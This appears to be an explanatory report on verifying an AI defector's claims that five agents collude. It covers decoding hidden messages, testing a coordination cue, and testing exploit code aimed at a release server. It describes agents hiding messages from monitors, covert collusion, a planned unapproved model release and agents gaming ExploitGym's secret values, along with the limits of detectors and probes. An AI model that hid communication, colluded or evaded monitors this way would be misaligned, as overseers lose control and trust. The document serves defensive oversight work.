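The defector should supply the decoder as a program, with the key as a separate value, and the team should store both before it chooses any messages. A program applies the same rules to every text, whereas a language model used as the decoder may output the expected message even if the text doesn't contain it.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hide short messages in replies to everyday requests and then decode them. They then changed one letter of the hidden message in texts that Google's model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, had decoded correctly. The model still returned the old message in 44 of 58 cases and returned the new one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. The model therefore did read the texts,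 but it seems to have corrected small changes towards the expected word. A defector that decodes by eye could similarly correct unclear text towards what it believes the accused agents are doing.

A truthful defector can also describe the code wrongly. In one part of the experiment, the researchers instructed the models to hide the message in binary. Their first checking program found no written-out binary in any of Gemini's 400 texts, yet Gemini recovered the message from 331 of them. It had mostly encoded the digits in word lengths or first letters, which wasn't in the instructions. If a defector reported only the rule that the bloc had agreed on, a decoder built from that rule might find nothing. The defector should try its program on a few old messages before submitting it.

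Asking another model to decode the messages isn't conclusive either. On 158 texts that used the same kind of code, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. Across all 7,200 texts, Tailor and colleagues found 168 in which the decoding model missed a message that a program could reconstruct.

### Running the decoder

The team runs the stored program on several kinds of text. The table shows what to expect if the defector's claim is true.

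| Text | Key | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Accused agents' updates, chosen by the team | Defector's | Readable messages |
| The same updates | Wrong keys of the same length | Gibberish |
| Uninvolved agents' updates | Defector's | Gibberish |
| Accused agents' updates from before the code came into use | Defector's | Gibberish |

If wrong keys also produce readable text, the decoder is too loose. It might, for example, replace each piece of gibberish with the nearest English word. If a supposedly uninvolved agent's updates contain a message, the team may have found another member of the bloc, or an agent that copied a colleague's wording without knowing it contained a message.

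Wrong keys are a control that is very easy to run. A program can try a million of them and score each output by how closely its letter sequences resemble English, so nobody has to read the results. If none of the million outputs is readable, the 95% upper limit on the rate of readable outputs is three in a million, far lower than the team could show with sham triggers. Unrelated messages are also useful controls. Tailor and colleagues paired 1,500 texts with messages that nobody had hidden in them, and their procedures found no matches.

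The team should then compare the payloads with events that the defector couldn't have known about. Suppose a payload names one of the company's forty agents and one of eight working hours, and according to the records, that agent approved a change in that hour. If all the combinations are equally likely, the chance that a false payload would match is 1 in 320, and the chance that three would all match is about 1 in 33 million. A few agents probably make most of the approvals, so the team should use the actual frequency of each agent's approvals. It should also check that each message came before the event, and that the defector had no access to the calendar or queue that scheduled it.

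Such matches are much better evidence against particular agents than readable text alone. As Tailor and colleagues note, a successful reconstruction doesn't prove that anyone encoded the message on purpose. A dishonest defector could also have planted the code by writing a template for status updates with a payload already inside, waiting for the five agents to use it, and then reporting their updates as secret messages. The team can check for this by tracing the wording of each coded update to its first appearance in the company's records. A planted template also couldn't contain payloads about later events that the defector couldn't predict.

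### Keys invented to fit

Suppose the decoder extracts the letters KTBQE from a status update. The key is a list of five numbers, one for each letter, and the decoder shifts each letter back by its number, wrapping from A to Z where necessary. The key 25, 15, 1, 6, 12 gives the payload LEAKS, and the key 25, 25, 14, 14, 23 gives LUNCH. Every five-letter word has a key, which anyone can find by subtraction.

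A one-time pad is a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Nobody can break the cipher by studying the coded message, because every payload of the right length is equally consistent with it. For the same reason, a pad that the defector produces afterwards proves nothing, since the defector could have chosen an incriminating sentence and worked out the pad that yields it.

The pad is good evidence if someone recorded it before the accused agents sent the messages. The team might find it in an archived file that no agent could alter. Or the defector can hand over the part of the pad that the bloc hasn't used yet, and the team can wait for new messages. In both cases the defector couldn't have constructed the pad to fit the messages, but the team still has to rule out that the defector wrote or influenced the messages to match it.

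If a program instead expands a short key into a long stream of numbers, the defector can choose only the key. The stream may be as long as the message, but the defector can't produce whatever payload it likes.

### How much decoded text is enough

With a short key, a false payload can still turn up by chance if the message is short too. Shannon worked out how long a message must be before this becomes unlikely. He called this length the unicity distance:

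unicity distance = key entropy ÷ redundancy per character

Key entropy is the number of bits needed to pick out one key from all possible keys. For a randomly chosen 128-bit key, it is 128 bits. Redundancy measures how predictable the language is. A letter from a 26-letter alphabet could carry 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of meaningful English carries only about 1.5, because readers can often guess it from the letters before it. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. The unicity distance is then 128 ÷ 3.2, or 40 characters.

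In *Theoretical Security*, Pommerening derives the distance from the expected number of meaningful readings, which is the number of keys times 2^−(length × redundancy). For a 128-bit key, this gives the following figures.

| Length of payload | Wrong keys expected to give readable English |
|---|---|
| 20 characters | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 30 characters | 4 billion |
| 40 characters | 1 |
| 50 characters | 1 in 4 billion |
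| 60 characters | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ |

A payload of exactly 40 characters is therefore not enough. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, suggests adding a margin of perhaps 50% because estimates of redundancy are rough, which would bring the payload to 60 characters, or about a dozen words. The cover text may have to be much longer. If a code carries one bit per word and uses five bits for each letter, a 60-character payload takes 300 words of status updates.

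The formula assumes that the payload is ordinary English, but agents might instead send compressed data or bare numbers. If the payload is "4417", every wrong key that gives four digits looks just as plausible, and no message is long enough to identify the right key. The team then has to rely on whether the decoded messages match events. A checksum, a few extra digits that the sender computes from the rest of the message, makes a key easier to test. A wrong key would pass a 32-bit checksum only once in about four billion tries, whatever the payload looks like.

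### Everything adjustable counts as key

The figure of 40 characters holds only if the defector could have adjusted nothing but the 128-bit key. Shapiro argues that every arbitrary choice in a decoding procedure counts as part of the key. Shapiro's example is a 14-line poem in a sixteenth-century book. The first letters of its lines spell "Thomas Sebillet", whom scholars now accept as the author. If the book has five prefatory poems, and the name could be at the beginnings or ends of the lines, there are only ten places to look. If the decoder could instead pick any of the first ten letters in each line, there would be 10¹⁴ ways to read the poem, and finding a name would mean very little.

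The same accounting works for much messier codes. In 1969, a serial killer who called himself the Zodiac mailed a message of 340 symbols, which three codebreakers solved in 2020. Their solution has misspelled words, a displaced letter and a phrase that doesn't follow the general reading order. To test whether they could have bent the rules until English appeared, Joachim von zur Gathen, in *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, counted every choice and exception in the solution as part of the key. The table that assigns letters to symbols came to 296 bits, the division into sections and the reading order to 22, and an allowance for 25 exceptions to 244. The total of about 563 bits gives a unicity distance of 152 symbols, less than half the length of the message, so the solution stands.

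In that calculation, each exception took about ten bits. At 3.2 bits per character, the defector's decoder would need to produce about three more characters of readable payload to offset each one. If the defector adds a rule to its claim, the team can add the bits needed to state it to the size of the key.

If the defector wrote the decoder, the program could contain many hidden choices. A program that compresses to 1,000 bytes could in principle hold 8,000 bits of key, and the test would then need 2,500 characters of payload. This is an overestimate because most of any program is routine code. But the program could also contain the messages it appears to extract, so somebody should read the code.

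Messages that the defector has never seen largely avoid this difficulty. If the team chooses them after storing the program, the defector has only one try, and the size of the key no longer matters. The chance of getting even 20 characters of readable English by coincidence is then about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹. But a member of the bloc has probably read most of its messages, so there may be few unseen ones. The team should use those first and apply the unicity distance to the rest.

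### Searching until something turns up

Suppose each decoder has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting something incriminating from an innocent update. A defector that tries a thousand decoders on each of a thousand updates makes a million tries. It will get one success on average, and has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If it reports only the success, the team sees what looks like a one-in-a-million result.

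If the team knows the number of tries, it can easily correct for them. A million tries add about 20 bits to the key, which six more characters of readable payload would offset. But the defector may not disclose its failures or even think of them as failures. The team can look for them in the records of what the defector ran.

Shapiro describes a literary case in which R. L. Winnick noticed that three lines of Shakespeare's sonnets contain every letter of the name "Wriothesley" twice. Shakespeare had dedicated two earlier books to Henry Wriothesley, the Earl of Southampton. The sonnets have more than 2,100 lines, and Shapiro calculates that chance would produce about three such lines. Winnick ran the right control by checking sonnets by other poets, and found the same rate. He then defended the claimed code by pointing out that the letters were close together and that the three lines were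 especially significant. Shapiro replies that one can nearly always find such details afterwards.

The team also has to count all the payloads that would have impressed it. If the decoder produces "agent 4 approve", the relevant probability is that of getting any equally damning message, such as "agent 2 delay". Shapiro does this for a coded note of eight letters in an early copy of Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*. Shifting each letter by 12 places gives "Lo: Lester", which probably means Lord Leicester. There are 24 possible shifts and about 110 billion sequences of eight letters. Shapiro allows for 10,000 sequences that would have made sense and puts the chance of a false reading at 1 in 458,000, so even eight letters can be convincing if there are few enough possible keys.

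### Codes that work only some of the time

Models make mistakes when they encode, so a real payload may come out partly garbled. The team then needs a test that measures how far the output is from chance. Developers already use one to recognise text from their own models. They give the output a watermark, a faint statistical pattern that only someone with the key can detect. In one common design, the key determines which words count as favoured at each point in the text, and the model chooses favoured words somewhat more often than it otherwise would. The detector counts them and computes a z-score:

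z = (favoured words found − number expected by chance) ÷ standard deviation

If half of all words are favoured, a text of 200 words without the watermark should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is 4.2. A wrong key would give a count this high about once in 75,000 tries.

The same calculation works for a garbled payload if the defector has stated in advance what the message should be. The team counts the decoded bits that match the prediction and compares that count with the half expected to match by chance.

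The penalty for many tries applies here too. A defector that searched through a million keys would expect to find about 13 with a z-score of 4.2 or more. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at one in a million after a million tries, the team would have to require a z-score of about 7.

The formula also assumes that each word is an independent trial, but status updates often repeat the same phrases. If "all tests passed" happens to contain three favoured words, an agent that writes it twenty times will get a high score even if it isn't using a code. The team should measure how much scores vary among uninvolved agents. If the standard deviation of those scores is 2 instead of the expected 1, a score of 4.2 is only 2.1 standard deviations above normal, which happens by chance about once in 55 cases.

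### Testing whether the payload helps anyone

Hidden messages are useful only to agents that can read them, and this provides another way to test for them. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, give the same text to two agents of similar ability, one that knows the code and one that doesn't, and measure how much it improves each agent's performance on a task. They call the difference the steganographic gap. As a share of the first agent's gain, it is

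gap = 1 − (gain without the code ÷ gain with the code).

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track coin flips using codewords, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The model's written reasoning improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text improved the accuracy of a model that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" by 37 points, so the gap, as a fraction of the first model's gain, was 0.29. For a model that had learned none of the codewords, the gap was 0.92.

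The security team could adapt this to test a key, although Anwar and colleagues didn't try it. The team would give a trusted model the accused agents' old updates and ask it to predict what those agents did next. It would predict once with the updates alone, once with payloads decoded using the defector's key, and once with the output from a wrong key. If only the defector's key improves the predictions, the payloads contain information about the agents' behaviour.

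This version doesn't need the accused agents' cooperation. In the original method, an agent that knows the code could hide the gap by underperforming on purpose. The team still has to choose the right task, because a message about approvals won't help anyone predict file deletions. The team will also miss a message that takes effect only after the period it examines. And a gap can arise because one agent is more capable than the other, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several agents without the code.

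### Codes the team cannot test in this way

Some codes have no key that the defector could hand over. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without naming the applicants' nationality. The untrained version of the model predicted the loan decision from these summaries with 88% accuracy, the same as the trained model, so reading them required no secret. If the defector explains a code like this, the team can check it by asking any capable model to rate the tone of the messages.

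A code that exists only in the weights of models with shared training is harder to test. The defector can read the messages but can't explain how, so it has to do the decoding itself. The team can remove the senders' names from a shuffled mixture of coded and ordinary updates that the defector hasn't seen, give them to a locked copy of it, and compare its readings with later events. A related model without the shared training serves as the control, in place of a wrong key. This test is weaker than running a decoding program, because the defector may guess from context and nobody can inspect how it reached its answer.

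If the company has deleted the accused agents' updates, even a correct key has nothing to decode. Stored summaries usually lose the hidden message too, and software that tidies up spacing and punctuation can destroy it. A company that wants to test such claims has to keep the exact text. Otherwise the team can only wait for new messages, and the bloc may have changed its code once it noticed that a member was missing.

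A careful bloc may change its key every day and delete the old ones. A truthful defector would then hold only one day's key, which would fail on every other day's messages. The defector should state in its written claim when each key was valid, so that the team doesn't count those failures against it. If the daily keys all come from one master secret, the team can ask for the secret and test it on the whole archive. If each day's key is random, the defector can prove only what the bloc sent on the days whose keys it still has, and one day's messages may contain fewer than 60 characters of payload.

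## Testing a claimed coordination signal

Suppose the defector also says that when one of the five accused agents ends a status update with "over to you", the other four approve that agent's next code change even if it has a fault. The phrase hides no text for a decoder to recover, so to find out whether it is a signal, the team has to test whether other agents act differently after seeing it. This takes longer than running a decoder, because each use of the cue produces only one decision per reader, and agents approve many changes without the cue.

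### Conventions and focal points

A convention is a rule that members of a group follow because each expects the others to follow it. If the bloc set one explicitly, in a message telling members to approve whatever comes after the phrase, the team can ask the defector for that message.

Agents can also settle on a choice without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the others to pick it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling describes asking people to name heads or tails, with a prize for partners who gave the same answer. The rules favoured neither side, but 36 of 42 people said heads.

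Copies of one model may converge on a signal more easily than people do, because the same options stand out to all of them. In experiments by Motwani and colleagues, copies of GPT-4 often chose the same simple code without communicating. If the five agents converged on "over to you" this way, then, as with tacit collusion, the defector has no message to hand over and can only describe the cue and the response.

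Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only if the agents have communicated, even if just through intermediaries or by watching one another's actions, and otherwise calls it coordination. The distinction matters little for whether the company should block the faulty code, but a lot for whether it should blame five particular agents.

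### The backward test

In the backward test, the team checks whether the claimed rule predicts the agents' past behavior. It first seals the defector's statement of the cue, the response and the agents involved, then scores the rule against the logs.

A good score isn't enough, because the defector may have read the logs and picked a rule that fits them. The penalty for many tries applies here as it does to decoders. With 1,000 phrases and 15 choices of who responds and how, there are 15,000 possible rules, and two or three should reach a z-score of 3.6 by luck alone.

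The team should therefore compare the claimed rule with rules that other agents fit to the same data. It can give ten comparable agents the logs that the defector could read and ask each to find the best rule it can. It then scores all the rules on logs that neither the defector nor the ten agents have seen. The results might look like this.

| Rule | Correct predictions on the shared logs | Correct predictions on the unseen logs |
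|---|---|---|
| The defector's rule | 78% | 77% |
| The best of the ten fitted rules | 84% | 61% |
| Always predict approval | 60% | 60% |

The fitted rule does better on the shared logs because an agent chose it to fit them. On the unseen logs its accuracy falls to 61%, barely better than always predicting approval, while the defector's rule predicts as well as before. The defector therefore probably knows something that a search of the shared logs wouldn't reveal. If the defector's rule had also fallen to 61%, the team would have no reason to prefer it to the invented ones.

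The team can also mistake a common cause for a signal. Agents may write "over to you" mainly after small, well-tested changes, which reviewers approve more often anyway. Comparing changes of similar size and quality helps, but the team can control only for differences it has thought of.

### Two human signalling schemes

*Detecting Cartels* distinguishes cartels discovered through their communication, for example when a member comes forward, from those suspected because of their prices or other behaviour. Each type includes a well-known signalling scheme.

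American makers of electrical equipment rigged bids in the 1950s. Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy* reports that the charges covered 1956 to 1959 and about $1.7 billion of business a year. In one part of the scheme, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Legal Corner* (2017), the phases of the moon determined which firm would win a contract. Someone who sees the moon can't tell whose turn it is without knowing the schedule. Time's *Corporations* says that some executives testified about their colleagues in return for immunity, and that the government completed its case with their evidence.

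Suppose an insider had given the team a schedule, written before the bids, that named which of four firms would be the low bidder on each of the next ten contracts. If each firm were equally likely to win each contract, a made-up schedule would get all ten right about once in a million tries. Members of such schemes cheat, so a real schedule might get only seven right, but a made-up one would do that well only about once in 285 tries. A match that close would be strong evidence of a rotation, although the team would still have to rule out innocent reasons for firms to take turns. For example, a firm that has just won a large contract may bid high on the next because its factory is full.

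The other scheme appeared in auctions of radio spectrum by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studied an auction of 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets, held from August 1996 to January 1997. Bidders could see one another's bids after each round. They could also bid any whole number of dollars, so choosing the last three digits of a large bid cost them almost nothing.

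USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest outbid McLeod in Waterloo, Iowa, with a bid of $313,378. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to retake Waterloo. It also bid for Rochester again. USWest then bid $62,378 in another of McLeod's markets. McLeod made no further bid for Rochester, and USWest won it.

A bid's final digits alone are weak evidence of a signal. If all 23,157 bids in the auction had random endings, about 23 would have ended in 378. One bidder, NorthCoast, ended many of its bids in 011 simply as a signature. Cramton and Schwartz therefore looked for a pattern of behaviour, using a program to find bids in markets where the bidder had shown no interest for ten rounds, against a rival that had just outbid it elsewhere. The bidder also had to have bid on the contested licence within two rounds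 of the suspected retaliation. The program found 559 candidates after round 40. The researchers checked these by hand, looked for coded bids earlier in the auction, and confirmed 37 episodes of retaliation.

Twelve of the 23 episodes with coded digits succeeded, as did 7 of the 14 without. These rates are almost the same, so there is no sign that the digits helped, perhaps because the retaliation was clear enough without them. However, the researchers excluded some cases in which the rival gave in very quickly or the bidder gave up after one attempt, so neither rate is reliable.

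Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly. They won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered, and in two of the three licence groups they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial and say the apparent signalling may be coincidental. The Rochester bids are good evidence that USWest was sending a threat, but they don't show that McLeod had agreed to anything. The market numbers were also public, so a careful reader of the bids could have worked out the code without an informer's explanation.

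### The forward test

In the forward test, the team randomly shows agents either the cue or a sham cue and compares what they do. The team should use isolated copies of the accused agents, with their notes and recent context, because the real agents might warn one another and the cue might trigger harmful actions.

In each trial, a copy reads a status update and then reviews a code change with a known fault. The update ends with either "over to you" or a sham such as "back to you", chosen at random, and is otherwise the same. As with triggers, the team should use many different shams.

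Suppose the copies approve the faulty change in 48 of 60 trials with the cue and in 30 of 60 with a sham. The rates are 80% and 50%, a difference of 30 percentage points. The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error:

z = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 60 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 60) = 0.30 ÷ 0.083 ≈ 3.6

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 to 46 points. If the cue had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in the predicted direction in fewer than one test in a thousand. Because the cue was assigned at random, the quality of the code can't explain this gap, though it might explain the gap in the logs.

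The formula assumes that the 120 decisions are independent. If the team instead writes 24 updates and shows each to copies of all five accused agents, copies that read the same update will tend to decide alike. If the correlation between their decisions is 0.3, the 120 decisions contain about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the z-score falls to 2.4. Chance would produce a z-score at least that high about once in 140 tests.

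Weaker signals take many more trials to detect. If the cue raises approvals only from 50% to 60%, the team needs about 390 trials with the cue and 390 with a sham cue for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

If the cue is hard to imitate, the team can remove it instead. The team lets copies of the accused agents write their own updates, and a program deletes the cue from a random half of those updates. The FCC similarly left bidders much less room to put messages in their bids when it later limited them to nine fixed increments. Removing the cue at random also lets the team compare otherwise similar cases with and without it.

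### Agents that react alike without agreeing

The forward test can show that the cue changes what the accused agents do, but not why. "Over to you" may sound as if the author has finished checking, which would make any reviewer less careful. Models with the same training are especially likely to share this reaction. The phrase may also be an honest convention for saying that the author has run the tests.

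The team can look for these explanations by repeating the test on other agents.

| Agents that see the cue and the shams | Likely explanation if the cue works on them too |
|---|---|
| A different model doing the same job | The ordinary meaning of the words |
| Copies of the same model with no notes or messages from the accused | Shared training |
| Agents with the same company instructions but no contact with the accused | Something in the instructions |

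The team should also test copies of the accused agents with their notes and past messages removed. If the cue stops working, the convention was probably in the removed text, and the team can restore it piece by piece to find out where.

These comparisons require more trials than the original test. Suppose uninvolved copies of the same model approve the faulty change in 33 of 60 trials with the cue and 30 of 60 with a sham, a difference of 5 points. The cue's effect is then 25 points larger on the accused agents than on the uninvolved copies. But this comparison combines the uncertainty in all four rates, so its z-score is only 2.0. The team would need about 190 trials in each of the four groups to return to 3.6.

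If the uninvolved copies react as strongly as the accused, that weakens the defector's story about five agents. But the company may have a larger problem, because every copy of the model might approve bad code after the phrase, either because the phrase is a focal point or because somebody trained the reaction into the model. In that case, the team should investigate the model and its training data before it does anything about the five agents.

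### Evidence from messages, traces and activations

The team may also have evidence about the accused agents that doesn't depend on the claimed cue. If it finds a message in which the agents agree to use "over to you", it still has to check whether they do what they agreed.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that agents that plan to collude often don't follow through. They gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software work, whose best joint result the researchers could calculate. In the main tests, two of the six agents had a secret channel. The researchers measured each agent's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same. They then subtracted the pair's average regret from the other four agents' average to get the pair's "coalition advantage".

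Two Kimi-K2 models showed what the researchers call "collusion on paper". They planned to collude in their messages but often chose actions that didn't serve the plan. For one of the models, letting the pair choose first made little difference, which suggests that the agents had better options and didn't take them. With GPT-4.1-mini, a second model that read the messages found little collusion, but the pair's advantage rose by 18.5% over the baseline.

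A message that sets up a signal can confirm that the agents discussed it, but not that they follow it. The coalition advantage could help confirm that the accused agents gain at others' expense, if the team can calculate the best possible result for the agents' tasks. It can't identify the cue, but the team could compare the advantage on tasks with and without the claimed cue.

Another approach is to look for hidden coordination in the traces agents leave, such as messages, tool calls and timing. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that combines several measures of these traces and sets its alarm threshold using episodes known to be honest. The published performance figures are placeholders for experiments still to come, so nobody knows how well the detector works. Part of the method could still help identify which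 agents are involved.

A shuffling test checks whether a pattern depends on which agents are involved. Suppose the five accused agents approved one another's faulty changes 40 times last month. The company's forty agents form 658,008 possible groups of five, and the team can count such approvals within each group. If only 60 groups reach 40 approvals, the accused are very unusual. But agents on the same project review one another's work more often, so the team should compare groups with similar duties. The agent that reported the five might also have accused them because it had seen the same figures.

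Ghanem also proves a limit on detection from traces alone:

share of collusion caught ≤ false alarm rate + √(ε ÷ 2)

Here ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, which measures how statistically different they are. If ε is 0.005, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 6% of collusion. A defector can help by revealing the colluders' rule, because ε depends on what the verifier knows. Approvals that would otherwise look ordinary may look very odd to a verifier who knows the rule. The limit also assumes that the verifier only watches, but in a forward test the verifier intervenes.

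If the team has access to the agents' activations, it can run probes on them. Probes are simple classifiers trained to recognise a state such as collusion. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committees of four agents in which two secretly steered the vote. The probes separated colluding committees from honest ones perfectly, even in subject areas left out of their training. But on six new kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false alarm rate of 1%. The new tasks included only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1% rate properly.

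The same researchers also tested a true coordination signal in blackjack. Each pair of agents invented signals in private beforehand. One agent then counted cards and hid the count in its table talk, and its partner adjusted its bets accordingly. The researchers checked that the signals worked by comparing the bets with the card count, which is a form of backward test. The best method for each of four models scored at least 0.99 out of 1, where 0.5 is chance, although the probes were trained only on committees. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs.

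Collusion that nobody had requested was much harder to detect. In a task where agents sometimes accepted work they couldn't properly check, the best of five detection methods scored 0.73 and three did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether those agents were colluding deliberately or just using poor judgement.

Even a correct alarm may not mean that an agent colluded. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested the same type of probe on agents that were told to collude but refused. The probe couldn't tell them from colluders, scoring 0.46. A probe trained with refusers as examples of innocent agents scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction to collude and private messages from the text the model was processing. The probe mostly detected the instruction rather than the decision to follow it.

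A probe could therefore support a claim that the accused agents received a collusive instruction, but it might also flag an agent that refused, perhaps even the defector. Another probe, trained on agents that had the same instruction and made different choices, came closer to detecting the decision. It caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, which is too few to clear an agent it doesn't flag. The team could learn more by taking probe readings during the forward test. If the readings change after the cue but not after a sham cue, and only in the accused agents, that would support the claim that the cue means something special to them.

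### When the bloc changes the signal

Unlike a backdoor, a signal is easy to replace. The bloc can change it with one message, and has good reason to do so when a member goes missing or starts talking to the security team. In the spectrum auction, AT&T used coded digits successfully in round 20 and then retaliated without them. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that AT&T didn't want to attract the FCC's attention.

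A failed live test may mean only that the signal is out of date. Suppose the defector's claim has a 50% chance of being true, a real signal still in use passes the test 90% of the time, and a false or abandoned one passes 5% of the time. If the bloc hasn't changed the signal, a failure lowers the probability that the claim is true to about 10%. If there is a 50% chance that the bloc has changed it, a failure lowers that probability only to about 36%.

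Old logs are often better evidence than a live test if the accused agents couldn't edit them, because the bloc can't change what its members have already done. The team should preserve the logs as soon as the defector comes forward, along with copies of the accused agents, their notes and any shared files they consult. It can then run the forward test on copies from before the defection, which contain no information about it. A live test should come last, because an unexpected cue could alert the bloc that somebody has revealed the signal.

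The defector may say that its rule worked until it left, when the bloc changed the signal. That is plausible, but a rule that was merely fitted to the old logs would also fail on new ones. The team can distinguish these explanations only by testing the rule on old logs that the defector never saw. If the rule works on those too, the defector's explanation is believable, though the bloc might also have deliberately used a false signal in front of the defector.

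A bloc might reserve a signal for a single occasion, such as the start of an attack, which leaves no past behaviour to check. The team can then run only the forward test, using archived copies in a setting realistic enough for them to respond. If they don't respond, the claim may be false, or the copies may have been waiting for a further condition that the defector didn't know about.

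## Testing planned exploit code

A bloc that reserves a signal for the start of an attack may also have written the tools for it. Suppose the defector hands over a program and says the five accused agents wrote it to break into the company's release server, the machine that controls which software goes live. That access would let them release the customer-service model without the security team's approval. The team can find out fairly quickly whether the program works, but will have much more trouble establishing whether the five agents wrote it, and why.

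### Flaws, exploits and proofs of concept

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner forbids. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to do this. A proof of concept only shows that the flaw is real, often by crashing the software.

Many real flaws are of little use to an attacker. The agents in the July 2026 incident were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into each program through one particular vulnerability. According to Wijk and colleagues, its developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs.

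Even a serious flaw may be hard to exploit. In September 2026, the developers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, confirmed a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. Among other conditions, the attack requires an upload of about 135 KB and a pattern of memory use that varies from system to system. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, expects most attempts to end in a crash. The defector should therefore say in its written claim whether its program crashes the release server or takes control of it.

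### The function test

In outline, the test has four steps.

1. Build an isolated copy of the release server, with the same software versions and settings but invented data.
2. Run the defector's program and check that it has the predicted effect.
3. Fix the flaw that the defector named, change nothing else, and run the program again. The effect should disappear.
4. Check that the repaired copy still does its normal work.

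The team should build the copy itself, because a defector that supplied one could add the flaw to it. The third step shows whether the program depends on the flaw the defector described. If the effect persists, the repair is incomplete or the program uses a different flaw. The fourth step is necessary because a repair that breaks the server will also stop the exploit. The team should also send harmless input of the same kind to the unrepaired copy, to check whether it crashes even without the exploit.

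If the program is supposed to read protected data, the team can put a random number in a protected file and see whether the program retrieves it. ExploitGym uses secret values in a similar way, but it calculates them from information about the task. Within hours, the July agents had worked out the formula and could produce the right value without breaking into the target. The team should therefore draw the number at random after receiving the program. If the number is 128 bits long, nobody can realistically guess it.

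Some exploits work only occasionally, so one failed run is weak evidence that a program doesn't work. If the program succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that ten runs on fresh copies all fail is only about 3%.

### Code that attacks its tester

The program may do more than the defector says. It might try to escape from the test machine, or do nothing harmful during the test and attack later when somebody runs it elsewhere. The team should use a separate machine that holds no real passwords or customer data, and erase that machine after each run.

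The test machine should have its own copy of everything it needs, because cutting it off from the internet isn't enough if it still shares an internal service with other machines. The July agents exchanged messages through an internal repository that they all installed software from.

The team should also record the test from outside the machine, because a program that takes control of the machine can falsify any log kept there. No agent should run the test, least of all the defector or the accused. If the team uses an AI model to read the code, that model should have no tools, because comments in the code could contain instructions addressed to it. The same precautions apply if the defector supplies a decoder for a hidden code, since the decoder is also a program from an untrusted source.

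A proposed repair can be dangerous too. In November 2026, curl's developers assessed 45 AI-generated reports, many with suggested repairs. As Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, one report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. That was presumably a mistake, but a hostile defector could do the same deliberately. The team should write its own repair or review the defector's as carefully as it reviews the exploit.

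A working exploit remains dangerous after the test, so the team should encrypt it, limit access to a few people, and report the vulnerability to whoever maintains the software.

### What happens when reports come with proof

Software projects have received many AI-written claims about flaws, and their experience suggests how much demanding working proof can achieve. During 2025 and early 2026, curl received so many worthless reports that it stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out rewards.

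The worthless reports then largely disappeared, even though people kept using AI to write reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote in April that almost every report now involved AI and that 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. By May it was receiving more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

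Stenberg, who wrote the guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, asks reporters to include a reproducer, ideally a self-contained script that makes the flaw appear. Without one, the developers have to write it themselves. The report of the serious flaw in September included a complete test environment, and the security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

The 45 reports in November came from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, and each had a reproducer.

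| Developers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. Still, the reproducers were much better at showing whether something went wrong than whether it mattered. Checking them also took the developers days of intense work, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

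It is hard to say how much of curl's improvement came from asking for proof, because the project also stopped paying for reports, and AI models got better at finding flaws.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, applied a stricter rule. Automated systems searched open-source software for flaws, and to get credit for finding one they had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", an input that made the software fail in a way the organisers' tools could detect. This meant nobody had to judge a written explanation. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 that they hadn't. The same test worked for both kinds, because it only required an input that triggered the flaw.

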